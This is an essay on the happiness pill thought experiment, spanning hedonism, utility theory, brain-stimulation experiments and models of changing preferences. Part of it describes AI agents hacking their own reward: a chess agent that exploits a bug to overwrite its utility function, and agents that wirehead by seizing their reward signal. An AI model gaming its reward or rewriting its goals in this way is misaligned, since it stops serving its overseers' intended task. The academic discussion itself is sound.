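# The happiness pill, reward-maximising agents and what refusal shows about preferences

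## The pill, the two choosers and the meaning of coherence

The happiness pill is a thought experiment about what people want and what makes a life go well. Someone offers you a pill that guarantees happiness from now on, but you would have to give up much of what you currently care about, such as your work or your attachment to particular people. You have to decide before you swallow it. The best-known related thought experiment comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagined a machine that would give its user any experience on request while the user's body floated in a tank. Economists have studied similar choices as cases of changing tastes, and computer scientists have studied programs that can rewrite their own goals.

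A reward-maximiser ranks outcomes only by the total reward or pleasure it will receive, so it takes the pill. Most people say they would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2014 study by Weijers in which 84% of participants declined Nozick's machine.

People who would take the pill and people who would refuse it can find each other baffling. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock that he would not voluntarily take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery. Stock answered that the pill would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. Each man's attitude surprised the other. They did not disagree about what the pill would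 do, but Stock thought the extra fun settled the matter in its favour, whereas Yudkowsky thought it made the pill dangerous.

### Pleasure, reward, preference and utility

Pleasure is how good an experience feels to the one who has it. In computer science, reward is a number that a learning system receives after acting, and its training or planning is designed to increase that number. A chess program can receive a reward of 1 for winning without enjoying anything. A preference is someone's comparison of any two things, including events they will never experience. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

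Most of the confusion comes from the word "utility", which has changed its meaning. Economists once used it to mean pleasure, and said that a person preferred X to Y because X gave more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how they came to treat preference as the basic notion instead. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately, so social scientists should record only which of two options a person ranks higher. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then showed how to derive numerical utilities from choices between lotteries. If a person's choices satisfy a few conditions, there is a function whose expected value (the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is always higher for the lottery the person prefers. The choices fix this function except for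 its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

That theorem doesn't restrict what the person cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* points out that the function need not represent what Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, meant by utility. A miser and a martyr can both maximise utility. So if a person maximises utility, her preferences are consistent enough for numbers to represent them, but she may not care about pleasure at all.

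Discussions of the pill can easily confuse the two senses of utility. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning and utilitarian ethics, concludes from Nozick's example that "the rational utility maximizing agent will hook itself up to a machine". This is true if utility means the best feelings possible, but not if the agent's utility function gives enough weight to something the machine cannot supply. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats the standard reinforcement-learning agent as a special case of a utility maximiser, in which the utility of a history equals the last reward received. Most utility functions do not have this form.

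What a person wants can also differ from what that person enjoys. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, gives the example of a small child who points at a hot coal and insists on having it. The child's preference is strong, but satisfying it would hurt a great deal. A footnote adds that some experiments with electrical brain stimulation may have made people want more stimulation without enjoying it much.

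Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. Prudential hedonism is the claim that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Some of Weijers's participants declined the machine because they had responsibilities to others. Their refusal is evidence against psychological hedonism but not against prudential hedonism, because they may well believe that the machine would be best for them.

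### Three kinds of pill

An experience pill replaces the taker's experience of the world with pleasant experiences. An evening in a virtual-reality headset is a mild, temporary case, in which the wearer might enjoy the view of a mountain that isn't there. People who refuse a permanent version may do so because they want to stay in contact with the world, so their refusal doesn't show whether they would mind feeling better.

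A mood pill raises pleasure without changing beliefs or preferences. Ibuprofen does this on a small scale. Yudkowsky mentions taking it for a headache while writing a blog post, and the post matters to him just as much afterwards. In *Happy-people-pills for all*, Walker argues that we have a moral duty to develop drugs of this type to make people in the normal range of happiness happier, perhaps by working out what is genetically different about the happiest people.

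Many people say they would refuse a mood pill, which is harder to explain. World Database of Happiness' *Study BBC (2006)* records a 2005 telephone poll of 1,001 people in the United Kingdom. Interviewers asked whether respondents would ever take a legal, over-the-counter drug that made them feel happy and had no side effects. "Definitely not" got 527 answers, "probably not" 194, "probably" 145 and "definitely" 117, so 72% refused even occasional use. In the same polling, according to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, 81% wanted the greatest happiness to be the government's prime objective, so indifference to happiness does not explain the refusals. Some respondents may not have believed in a drug without side effects. Others may want their feelings to fit their circumstances, in which case even a mood pill would take away something they value.

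When the researchers Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with what they called an "experience pill", acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their pill left the taker's perception of the world intact. Despite its name, it was therefore a mood pill in the sense used here.

A preference pill changes what the taker wants so that the new wants are easily satisfied. Appetite suppressants are an everyday example, since they make the dieter want less food. Most people don't object to losing an appetite. A pill that removed a parent's wish to see their children would be harder to accept, even if the parent never missed them afterwards. A parent who refuses it is being loyal to something they care about now, and the refusal raises the question of whether to judge the result by the parent's earlier or later preferences.

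### A worked example

The pill in the original puzzle combines these effects. In a small model of the choice, a life has an amount of pleasure *p* and an amount of achievement *a*, each from 0 to 10. Without the pill, *p* = 6 and *a* = 7. With it, *p* = 10 and *a* = 1, and the taker afterwards cares only about pleasure. The reward-maximiser considers only *p*, while the other chooser has the utility function 0.4*p* + 0.6*a*. Both apply the preferences they have when they choose.

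| Option | Pleasure | Achievement | Reward-maximiser's score | Score with 0.4*p* + 0.6*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| The pill | 10 | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| A pill that leaves achievement at 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 8.2 |

The reward-maximiser compares 10 with 6 and accepts. The other chooser compares 4.6 with 6.6 and refuses, but would take the pill in the bottom row, which scores 8.2. Its preferences don't change between these two answers, since the same weights produce both.

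If *w* is the weight on pleasure and 1 − *w* is the weight on achievement, the pill scores 10*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 9*w*, and life without it scores 6*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − *w*. The pill loses when 1 + 9*w* is less than 7 − *w*, which happens when *w* is below 0.6. The refusal therefore shows only that *w* is somewhere between 0 and 0.6. Someone with a weight of 0.59 would refuse the pill even though they care more about pleasure than about achievement.

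Further offers would narrow the range. In general, the threshold is the achievement lost divided by the sum of the achievement lost and the pleasure gained, which for the first pill is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. A milder pill that left achievement at 5 would have a threshold of 2/(2 + 4), or about 0.33. The person with weight 0.4 accepts the milder pill, by 7.0 to 6.6. An observer who saw this person refuse the first pill and accept the second could conclude that *w* lies between 0.33 and 0.6.

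The threshold also depends on how the chooser's life is going. If pleasure without the pill were 2 instead of 6, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to about 0.43, so a chooser with a weight of 0.5 would now accept the pill. The British poll shows a similar pattern, though for a drug with no stated drawback. People who would "definitely" take it averaged 6.16 on one of the poll's happiness measures, compared with 7.34 for those who answered "probably not".

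In the algebra, a person can value happiness very highly and still value other things, and there is evidence that real people do. LSE's *What would you trade to be happy?* (2017) reports a study of 13,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, who chose between descriptions of lives. About two-thirds preferred the life with higher subjective well-being, a person's own assessment of how they think and feel. They put it above income and career success, but not above health.

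The model makes the strong assumption that pleasure and achievement add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such weighted sums need the parts to be independent, so that an extra point of pleasure is worth the same whatever the level of achievement. Yudkowsky would reject this, since he thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and someone to take joy in it. Multiplying the two numbers would fit his view better, and he would still refuse the pill, by 42 to 10. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* raises the more radical doubt of whether people weigh their values on any common scale. If they do not, a person can refuse the pill even though there is no *w* to discover.

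### Four questions in "is it coherent?"

Critics sometimes call the reward-maximiser incoherent, and sometimes the refuser. They can mean at least four things by it, and the answers differ.

They may mean that the preferences are inconsistent. The usual tests are completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and transitivity (if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C). The classic argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she began with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. This can't happen to either of our choosers, because each ranks options by giving every one a single number, so its preferences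 cannot form a cycle. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes the core of the field as theorems that connect rational preferences to functions with a certain structure. Caring only for pleasure has that structure, and so does caring for pleasure and achievement in any fixed proportion, so consistency alone does not settle whether to take the pill.

Another complaint concerns dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it earlier judged best, unless it learns something new. Suppose the person with weights 0.4 and 0.6 has a terrible year in which pleasure falls to 0 while achievement stays at 7. That year scores 4.2 without the pill and 4.6 with it. The best plan seems to be to take the pill for the year, then stop and return to the old life, which scores 6.6. But by the end of the year the taker cares only about pleasure, compares 10 on the pill with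 6 in the old life, and does not stop, despite having learned nothing new. A chooser who foresees this has a reason to refuse the pill even in the terrible year. The reward-maximiser does not have this problem, because the pill does not change its ranking. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, discuss the general problem of how to choose rationally when one's preferences might change.

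An agent that can alter itself may end up with a goal that no longer guides its actions. Everitt and colleagues describe an artificial chess player whose utility is its reward, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on making legal moves and winning. It finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The new function scores a blunder as highly as checkmate, so it favours no move over any other. This is self-modification, in which an agent changes its own goals or way of choosing. An agent will make the replacement if it scores the future with the function it will have later, because that function gives every outcome a 1. It will leave its function alone if it scores the future with its current one and foresees that its altered self would win fewer games.

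Keeping the goal is not always enough, though. If the goal is reward itself, an agent can achieve it by seizing control of the reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines such an agent, whose utility is highest in states where it has fixed its own reward reading at 1. Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the reward signal or on the brain's reward system, though writers differ on whether changing one's own goals also counts. A person who cares only for pleasure and takes the pill is in the same position. They keep their goal and it still guides what they do, but it no longer requires them to accomplish anything.

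Finally, "incoherent" can loosely mean that no real person is like that, which is an empirical claim. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people about hypothetical choices, such as one between a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with about 6. Most of the surveys asked each respondent both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, and predicted happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. But the mismatches were systematic, and sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped to explain them. The match was weakest in scenarios that resembled important decisions in students' own lives. A later study by Benjamin and co-authors examined a real decision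 by asking students from 23 medical schools how they had ranked hospital training posts. Their rankings agreed with expected happiness about 70% to 80% of the time, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

A match of 83% is weak evidence that the reward-maximiser is a nearly accurate model of people, because a person with quite different values would also match its choices most of the time. Suppose that pairs of options differ in pleasure and in achievement independently, with normal distributions of equal spread. Someone who gives pleasure a weight of 0.4 and achievement a weight of 0.6 then picks the more pleasant option about 69% of the time, and more often still if pleasant options also tend to achieve more. The pill is designed to set pleasure and achievement against each other more sharply than most everyday choices do, with a gain of 4 in pleasure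 and a loss of 6 in achievement.

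## Before 1974: Pleasure as the only motive

Psychological hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only human motive, is much older than the happiness pill. Jeremy Bentham's main work on ethics, published in 1789, opens by placing mankind under two "sovereign masters", pain and pleasure, and the economist Francis Edgeworth described man in 1881 as a "pleasure machine". If this view is true, a person who refuses the pill must either have misjudged how pleasant it would be or be put off because the thought of taking it is unpleasant now.

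The doctrine is appealing partly because people are usually pleased when they get what they want, so it is easy to suppose that the pleasure was what they wanted all along. John Stuart Mill came close to this conclusion in 1861, when he argued that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. The doctrine also makes choice easy to model, because if people want only one thing, every decision becomes a comparison of amounts.

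A different argument supports prudential hedonism. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, imagines a man called Silvio who develops a cancer without symptoms and dies in a car accident before he learns of it. The tumour seems to have made his life no worse. Hedonists generalise from this case, holding that something that never affects how a life feels can't affect how well it goes.

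### Butler's argument

The English clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), attacked the claim that people desire only their own happiness. He distinguished self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections" for external things such as food, honour or another person's welfare. Butler thought that eating food is more enjoyable than swallowing a stone only because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. He concluded that the appetite must come before the pleasure and that it aims at the food. He explained all other enjoyment the same way. On this account, a victory pleases someone who wanted to win, and a friend's recovery pleases someone who wanted the friend to be well.

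He concluded from this that happiness consists in satisfying particular desires, so a person who had self-love and no other desire could not be happy at all.

Butler knew the argument that all my desires are mine, and the pleasure of satisfying them is mine too, so everything I do comes from self-love. He answered that this only stretches the word "self-love", and we would still need to distinguish a man who coolly works out his own advantage from one who ruins himself for revenge or for a friend. A hedonist can say that the vengeful man enjoys the thought of revenge, or can't bear the thought of giving it up. But if the hedonist is ready to give this kind of explanation for every possible action, no behaviour could count against the theory.

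The argument about the stone is less secure. In *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992), the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that a desire for food can lead to pleasure and still come from a desire for pleasure. Someone may want dinner because earlier dinners were pleasant. Butler could ask what made the first dinner pleasant, but his more serious problem is that some pleasures need no prior desire. Berridge and Kringelbach report in *Pleasure systems in the brain* (2015) that newborns given something sweet relax their faces and lick their lips on the first day of life. A baby who has never tasted sugar can hardly have wanted it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already made the same objection, using the pleasures of sight, hearing and smell.

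Butler sometimes requires only a "prior suitableness" between the object and the passion. A baby's taste for sugar would meet that condition, but so would any disposition to enjoy something, and a creature could have many such dispositions while wanting nothing except pleasure.

A weaker claim is still defensible. A being that desired only pleasure could enjoy sweetness, warmth, or an electric current in the right part of its brain, but it would miss the pleasures of victory, discovery and friendship to the extent that these depend on caring about something else. In ordinary life that is a large loss, but it gives the reward-maximiser no reason to refuse the pill. Butler's selfish man is unhappy because he lacks the desires that usually lead to pleasure, and the pill supplies pleasure without those desires.

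### The paradox of hedonism

Butler also argued that too much self-love works against a person's own interest. Someone who constantly attends to their own interest will overlook enjoyments that others are free to notice, much as an over-fond parent can harm a child. He wanted people to keep self-love within limits, not to give it up.

Sidgwick developed this into what he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism. He argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it becomes too dominant. A hunter who thinks mainly about his own enjoyment never gets caught up in the chase, and so enjoys it less. Study gives pleasure to people whose curiosity takes their minds off themselves. Sidgwick thought the effect was barely visible in passive pleasures of the senses, which a person can attend to and still enjoy.

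He did not think the paradox refuted hedonism. A person whose ultimate goal is pleasure can still best achieve it by attending to something else, just as someone who wants to fall asleep does better to read a dull book than to try hard to sleep. Suppose a tennis player gets 5 units of pleasure from a match when she monitors her own enjoyment and 8 when she cares about winning. Once in every ten matches, caring about winning makes her play on with a sore ankle, which reduces her pleasure by 10 units. Over ten matches, she gets 50 units by monitoring her enjoyment and 80 − 10 = 70 by caring about winning. A consistent pleasure-maximiser who could choose her own desires would therefore choose to care about winning.

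Oddly, this reply implies that the player acts against her own pleasure on the day of the sore ankle, and that an observer could not tell from her behaviour that she had adopted her love of winning for the sake of pleasure. If someone then offered her the happiness pill, she might refuse it because she now cares about tennis. Matthew Silverstein later used a similar possibility to defend hedonism. The reply also assumes that people can acquire such desires more or less deliberately. Sidgwick thought that anyone who saw the danger could do this without much difficulty, which seems optimistic for someone who has never cared about anything but pleasure.

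### Rats that stimulated their own brains

Until the 1950s the argument rested on introspection and everyday examples. Then, in 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal found that rats would work for an electric current in their own brains. The discovery was an accident, as Shizgal explains in *Brain Stimulation Reward*. Milner and another student had been testing whether stimulating a brainstem region involved in arousal would act as a reward, but their rats tended to avoid the places where they had been stimulated. In one rat that Olds prepared, the electrode missed this region and ended up much further forward. That rat kept going back to wherever it had last received the current.

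Olds and Milner reported a controlled experiment in 1954, which SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* describes. They implanted electrodes at various sites in the brains of 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever. For a total of 6 to 12 hours over several days, pressing the lever sent a current into the rat's brain at 0.5 to 5 volts. For another 1 to 2 hours, it did nothing. The researchers divided the time into 30-second periods and recorded the share in which the rat pressed the lever at least once.

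| Electrode site | Rats | Responding with current on | Responding with current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies deep in the middle of the brain, towards the front. Each rat's pressing with the current on was compared with its own pressing with the current off, so curiosity about the lever alone does not explain why the four septal rats pressed. The two rats in the bottom row pressed only when the current was off, which suggests that they disliked the current. The experiment gave only a rough map of the brain because it tested just one or two animals at most sites, but the effect in the septal rats was far too large to dismiss.

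These percentages do not distinguish 30 seconds with one press from 30 seconds with fifty. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported how often rats pressed a pedal. After the first hour, rats that received no current pressed it about five times an hour or less. Rats stimulated through electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, often pressed it about 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again at the same rate. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats crossed a grid that gave them more painful shocks than rats would endure for food after a day without eating. Shizgal cites a later experiment in which rats could get food only in the box where the current was available, and they kept pressing and starved.

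The drive seemed to vary between brain regions. One rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000 times a day, whether it had one hour or the whole day to do so. It seems to have had enough, whereas Olds saw no such limit with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

Most psychologists then held that a reward is only the reduction of some discomfort, such as hunger. Olds thought his results refuted this and gave the older hedonistic view a physical basis, with one set of brain sites that attracts the animal and a smaller set that repels it. He had already published a popular article titled "Pleasure Centers in the Brain" in 1956. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the original report more carefully described the stimulation as "rewarding in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself". This defines reward by behaviour, while the word "pleasure" adds a claim about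 what the rat feels.

### Wanting without liking

Human patients could say what the current felt like. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in a young man known as B-19, who stimulated himself eagerly and protested when the staff took the button away. Textbooks often cite him as proof that such electrodes produce intense pleasure. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) raises doubts about this. Heath never quoted B-19 saying that the current felt good. It made him want to press again and aroused him sexually, but it never brought him to orgasm or replaced his desire for sex. The missing quotation is fairly weak evidence, since Heath did list "feelings of pleasure" among the effects. But Heath had already written, in the abstract of a paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), that people will stimulate some sites at a high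 rate for reasons other than pleasure.

A later case fits that description better. In *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (1986), Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. At her worst, she pressed the button all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She reported erotic sensations, but also anxiety and extreme thirst. Other patients clearly enjoyed stimulation. In an extract on HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the physiologist José Delgado reports pleasurable sensations in three of his patients with epilepsy. The human cases show that brain stimulation can feel good, but that how often someone presses a button is a poor guide to whether it does.

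Experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, offered an explanation. In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, drugs and sex. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, believed this too until the evidence changed their minds. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes this history. Berridge's group measured pleasure in rats by watching their facial expressions. Like human babies, rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and a bitter taste makes them gape and shake their heads.

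The researchers injected rats with a poison that destroyed 98% to 99% of the dopamine in two of the main brain regions that use it. The rats then never ate or drank voluntarily, and they did not pursue any other reward. But when the researchers put a sweet solution directly into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did, which they should not have done if dopamine produced pleasure. The licking was not a fixed reflex, because the same solution made the rats gape after the researchers had trained them to dislike its taste. A drug that does not act on dopamine also made them respond more positively to another sweet taste. The rats had lost the motivation to get food, but they still seemed to enjoy it.

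The opposite change also occurs. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* describes electrodes that made rats eat more greedily without making them lick their lips more. Robinson and Berridge call the motivational process "wanting" and the response to pleasantness "liking". They use quotation marks because either can occur without a conscious feeling. In one study they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and insisted they had tried them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

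Robinson and Berridge now say that emotion researchers have mostly given up the idea that dopamine causes pleasure. They are assessing their own theory, and they admit that some prominent addiction researchers still write as if it did. Human studies give them good support, though. Drugs and diets that reduce dopamine lower people's desire for a reward without lowering how much they say they like it, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts such findings but treats them as exceptions. It argues that people normally want things according to how rewarding they are, and that wanting stops matching reward mainly when drugs, electrodes or illness interfere with dopamine.

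Researchers also disagree about what the self-stimulating rats were doing. Shizgal notes that some dispute the claim that electrodes produce "wanting" without "liking", and that nobody can observe a rat's feelings directly. He also describes an account in which the current imitates the brain's signal that something has turned out better than expected, so the rat learns to value the lever more and more whether or not it enjoys anything.

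On any of these accounts, an observer can't infer great pleasure from compulsive pressing. The rat that starved at its lever may have felt bliss, or a craving that was never satisfied. In *Are wireheads happy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, gives everyday examples of the difference. After one Pringle he badly wanted another, although the crisps tasted no better to him than before. He enjoyed every second of trying to write a novel, but never got past the second chapter.

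People often picture the pill as something like the rat's lever. Someone who refuses it with that picture in mind may be refusing a life of craving, which a pleasure-maximiser would also refuse. Even if nobody who took the pill ever wanted to stop, that would not prove that it works.

Addiction is also a problem for psychological hedonism. Robinson and Berridge describe people who still have strong urges to take a drug months or years after quitting, when they are not in withdrawal and no longer expect to like the drug much. If so, people are not motivated only by expected pleasure and relief from pain. A hedonist could answer that an urge is not an ultimate desire, and that many addicts wish they did not have it. But that answer gives up the simple claim that people always do what they expect to enjoy most.

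### Smart's electrode operator

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart discussed the rats well before the evidence about dopamine and assumed that they enjoyed themselves. In *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics*, which he revised for the 1973 book *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he imagined a man of the future with electrodes sticking out of his bald head. Separate electrodes give him the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He works a few hours a week in a comfortable, automated society and spends much of the rest of his time switching on the electrodes. Smart asked whether all our ethical planning should lead to this. He wanted to say that people were made for higher things, even though he believed that they were products of natural selection and not made for any purpose.

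As a utilitarian, Smart could not simply dismiss the operator. He thought crude pleasures often leave people with fewer pleasures later, whereas poetry or science goes on yielding new ones. He used this to explain why followers of Bentham, who counted only the amount of pleasure, usually agree in practice with followers of Mill, who ranked some pleasures above others. But it gives no reason to object to electrodes that work just as well every day.

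Smart then asked whether the operator is happy, which he distinguished from being contented. He held that "contented" only describes a person, while "happy" says that they are fairly contented and enjoy themselves much of the time, and also expresses a favourable attitude to that kind of contentment and enjoyment. If Ann calls Bob happy, she must be contented at the thought of Bob being in his state of mind, and at the thought of being in it herself if she had the chance. The word still has factual limits, because it would be absurd to call a man happy if he was in constant pain.

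On this analysis the operator is certainly contented, but whether to call him happy depends partly on the speaker. Two people can agree about every sensation he has and still disagree about whether to call him happy. The promise of a pill that "guarantees happiness" is therefore ambiguous. A chemist could guarantee contentment and enjoyment, but not that the customer will approve of them in advance. So a person could refuse the pill and still truthfully say that they want happiness more than anything else.

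That makes the refusal easier to understand but doesn't justify it. If "I would not really be happy" partly means "I don't like the thought of living that way", it can't also be an independent reason for disliking the thought. A person who views the operator's life with distaste may decline to call it happy. After the pill changes their attitudes, they could call it happy without having learned anything new about how it feels.

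## 1956 to 1984: Choices that change what the chooser wants

A person who takes the happiness pill will afterwards judge it by different standards from the ones she has now. Economists encountered a more ordinary version of this problem when people planned to save money and then spent it. Theories of saving treated the present date as fixed, so they described the best plan but not whether anyone would carry it out. In the mid-1950s, Robert Strotz, an economist at Northwestern University, found that people generally would not carry out such a plan.

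### Plans that a later self will not carry out

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955, often cited as 1956) imagined someone deciding how much of a fixed stock of goods to consume at each date. She multiplies the enjoyment she expects at each date by a weight, and picks the plan with the highest total. The weight can depend on the calendar date, as when champagne matters more on 26 September because it is her birthday, or on how far away the date is. Only the second kind of weight changes as the date approaches, and that change can make her prefer a different plan.

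Suppose a woman has a bottle of wine that would give her 10 units of pleasure next year or 16 the year after. She gives the present a weight of 1 and every later year a weight of 0.5. Today she compares 5 with 8, so she plans to wait. A year later she compares 10 with 8 and drinks the wine, although she has learned nothing new about it. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean behaviour like this, in which people appear to change their minds over time.

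Strotz proved that such a person is sure to keep to her plans only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that a date *d* years away has the weight *k*^*d* for some constant *k*. If *k* is 0.8, she compares 8 with 10.24 today and 10 with 12.8 next year. Both numbers grow by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and she waits.

The wine's owner cares only about pleasure, yet she breaks her plan. A reward-maximiser that gives all dates equal weight will not break its plan, but an impatient one may.

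Strotz called a person who doesn't notice the conflict a spendthrift. Someone who does notice it can precommit by removing later options or arranging a penalty for using them. Strotz chose to receive his university salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. The alternative, which he called consistent planning, is to reject every plan that one would later abandon and pick the best of the rest. Strotz thought people would always rather precommit if they were certain about the future, but they often keep their options open because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have.

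He also suggested that most people are born with a tendency to overvalue the near future. His evidence was casual. He mentioned people who resolve to give up smoking after the weekend, and shops that ask for no payment for two months. His remarks about the extravagance of poor families are weaker still, because the writers he cited attributed this extravagance to the insecurity of low and irregular incomes. The proof about constant rates does not depend on any of this.

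He thought that parents teach children to be thrifty. Some children learn only to behave consistently, while others' tastes change, so that as adults they find it unnatural to favour the near future at all. For this second group, upbringing works like a slow preference pill, and as adults they approve of the result.

Strotz ended by asking which date's preferences should have authority. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", he wrote, so comparing the interests of one person's earlier and later selves is as hard as comparing those of different people. He imagined brothers who share an estate. Each year the eldest, who controls the income, dies and the next brother takes over. The current head of the family can try to bind his successors, or favour the brothers he likes best while he still has the power. Strotz saw no neutral way to decide what the family wants.

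Strotz suggested letting people bind themselves if the arrangement starts a couple of years later. Mr Smith can probably judge between his 1960 self and his 1970 self as well as anyone, as long as neither is close to the present. Strotz was more worried about decisions that bring immediate pleasure but leave the person worse off later. It is unclear whether taking the happiness pill is one of these, because the later Smith no longer wants the things he gave up. Strotz thought the ethical questions were "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

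### The potential addict

In Strotz's model, a person's point of view shifts because time passes, whatever the person does. The economist Peter Hammond extended the analysis in "Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice" (1976) to tastes that change because of what the person chooses. His main example, as Lotito describes it in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, is a man deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The man would most like to use it while it is harmless and then stop, but if he starts, he will become an addict and prefer to continue.

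| Outcome | Rank before starting | Rank after starting |
|---|---|---|
| Use, then stop | Best | Below continuing |
| Never use | Middle | No longer possible |
| Use and continue | Worst | Above stopping |

He makes at most two decisions. He first decides whether to start. If he starts, he later decides whether to stop or continue.

A naive chooser ignores that his tastes will change. He likes "use, then stop" best, so he starts. By the time he has to decide whether to stop, he prefers to continue, and he ends up with the outcome he originally ranked worst.

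A sophisticated chooser works backwards. He sees that he would continue once he started, so "use, then stop" is not a real option. That leaves never using the drug or using it indefinitely, and he chooses never to use it.

Someone who can bind his later self does better. He might sign a contract with a clinic to cut off his supply on a fixed date. He then starts, stops on that date whether he wants to or not, and gets his first choice. Hammond, in *Rationality in Economics*, calls this "lateral thinking", because the chooser finds an option that was not in the original problem. His example is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks.

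Suppose that before starting he values "use, then stop" at 10, "never use" at 6 and "use and continue" at 0. A sophisticated chooser gets 6 without the contract and 10 with it, so he would give up as much as 4 to have it. If he thinks he has a probability *p* of stopping unaided, starting without the contract is worth 10*p* to him, and he should start only if *p* is above 0.6. The naive chooser acts as if *p* were 1. Many people who try addictive drugs know the danger but may overestimate *p*.

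Lotito also discusses the resolute chooser, an idea the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in 1990. The resolute chooser decides at the start to use the drug and then stop. He later stops because that was his plan, even though he would now rather continue. This gets him his first choice without a clinic. People can sometimes act against their preferences like this when the temptation is mild, but an addict may be unable to, so McClennen's solution is least convincing in Hammond's own example.

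Foresight helps the potential addict, but it can also make things worse. Suppose the bottle of wine would give its owner 10 units of pleasure this year, 16 next year, 26 the year after and 42 in the fourth year. As before, she weights the present at 1 and all later years at 0.5. If she is naive, she waits for two years because half of 42 is more than either 10 or 16. In the third year she compares 26 with 21 and drinks the wine. If she is sophisticated, she knows from the start that she would drink it in the third year. She therefore knows that next year she would compare 16 with 13, which is half of 26, and drink it. So today she compares 10 with 8, which is half of 16, and drinks it now.

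In a related model, *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) proves that this gap can be very large. Naive agents always collect at least 1/*b* of the best possible reward, where *b* measures how much they overweight the present, but sophisticated agents sometimes collect only an exponentially small fraction of it.

Hammond's example also assumes that the chooser knows how his tastes will change. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) builds on Hammond's later work and again uses the story of Odysseus. It studies decision trees that grow in ways the chooser could not have fully modelled. The first person to take a happiness pill might face such a tree.

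### What Hammond meant by coherent

According to the abstract of the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, Hammond calls a person's choices coherent if they correspond to a preference relation. An observer can test this by varying the options. If the drug were so addictive that nobody could stop, the man could only refuse it or keep taking it indefinitely. If the supply were certain to run out after a month, he could only refuse the drug or take it and then stop.

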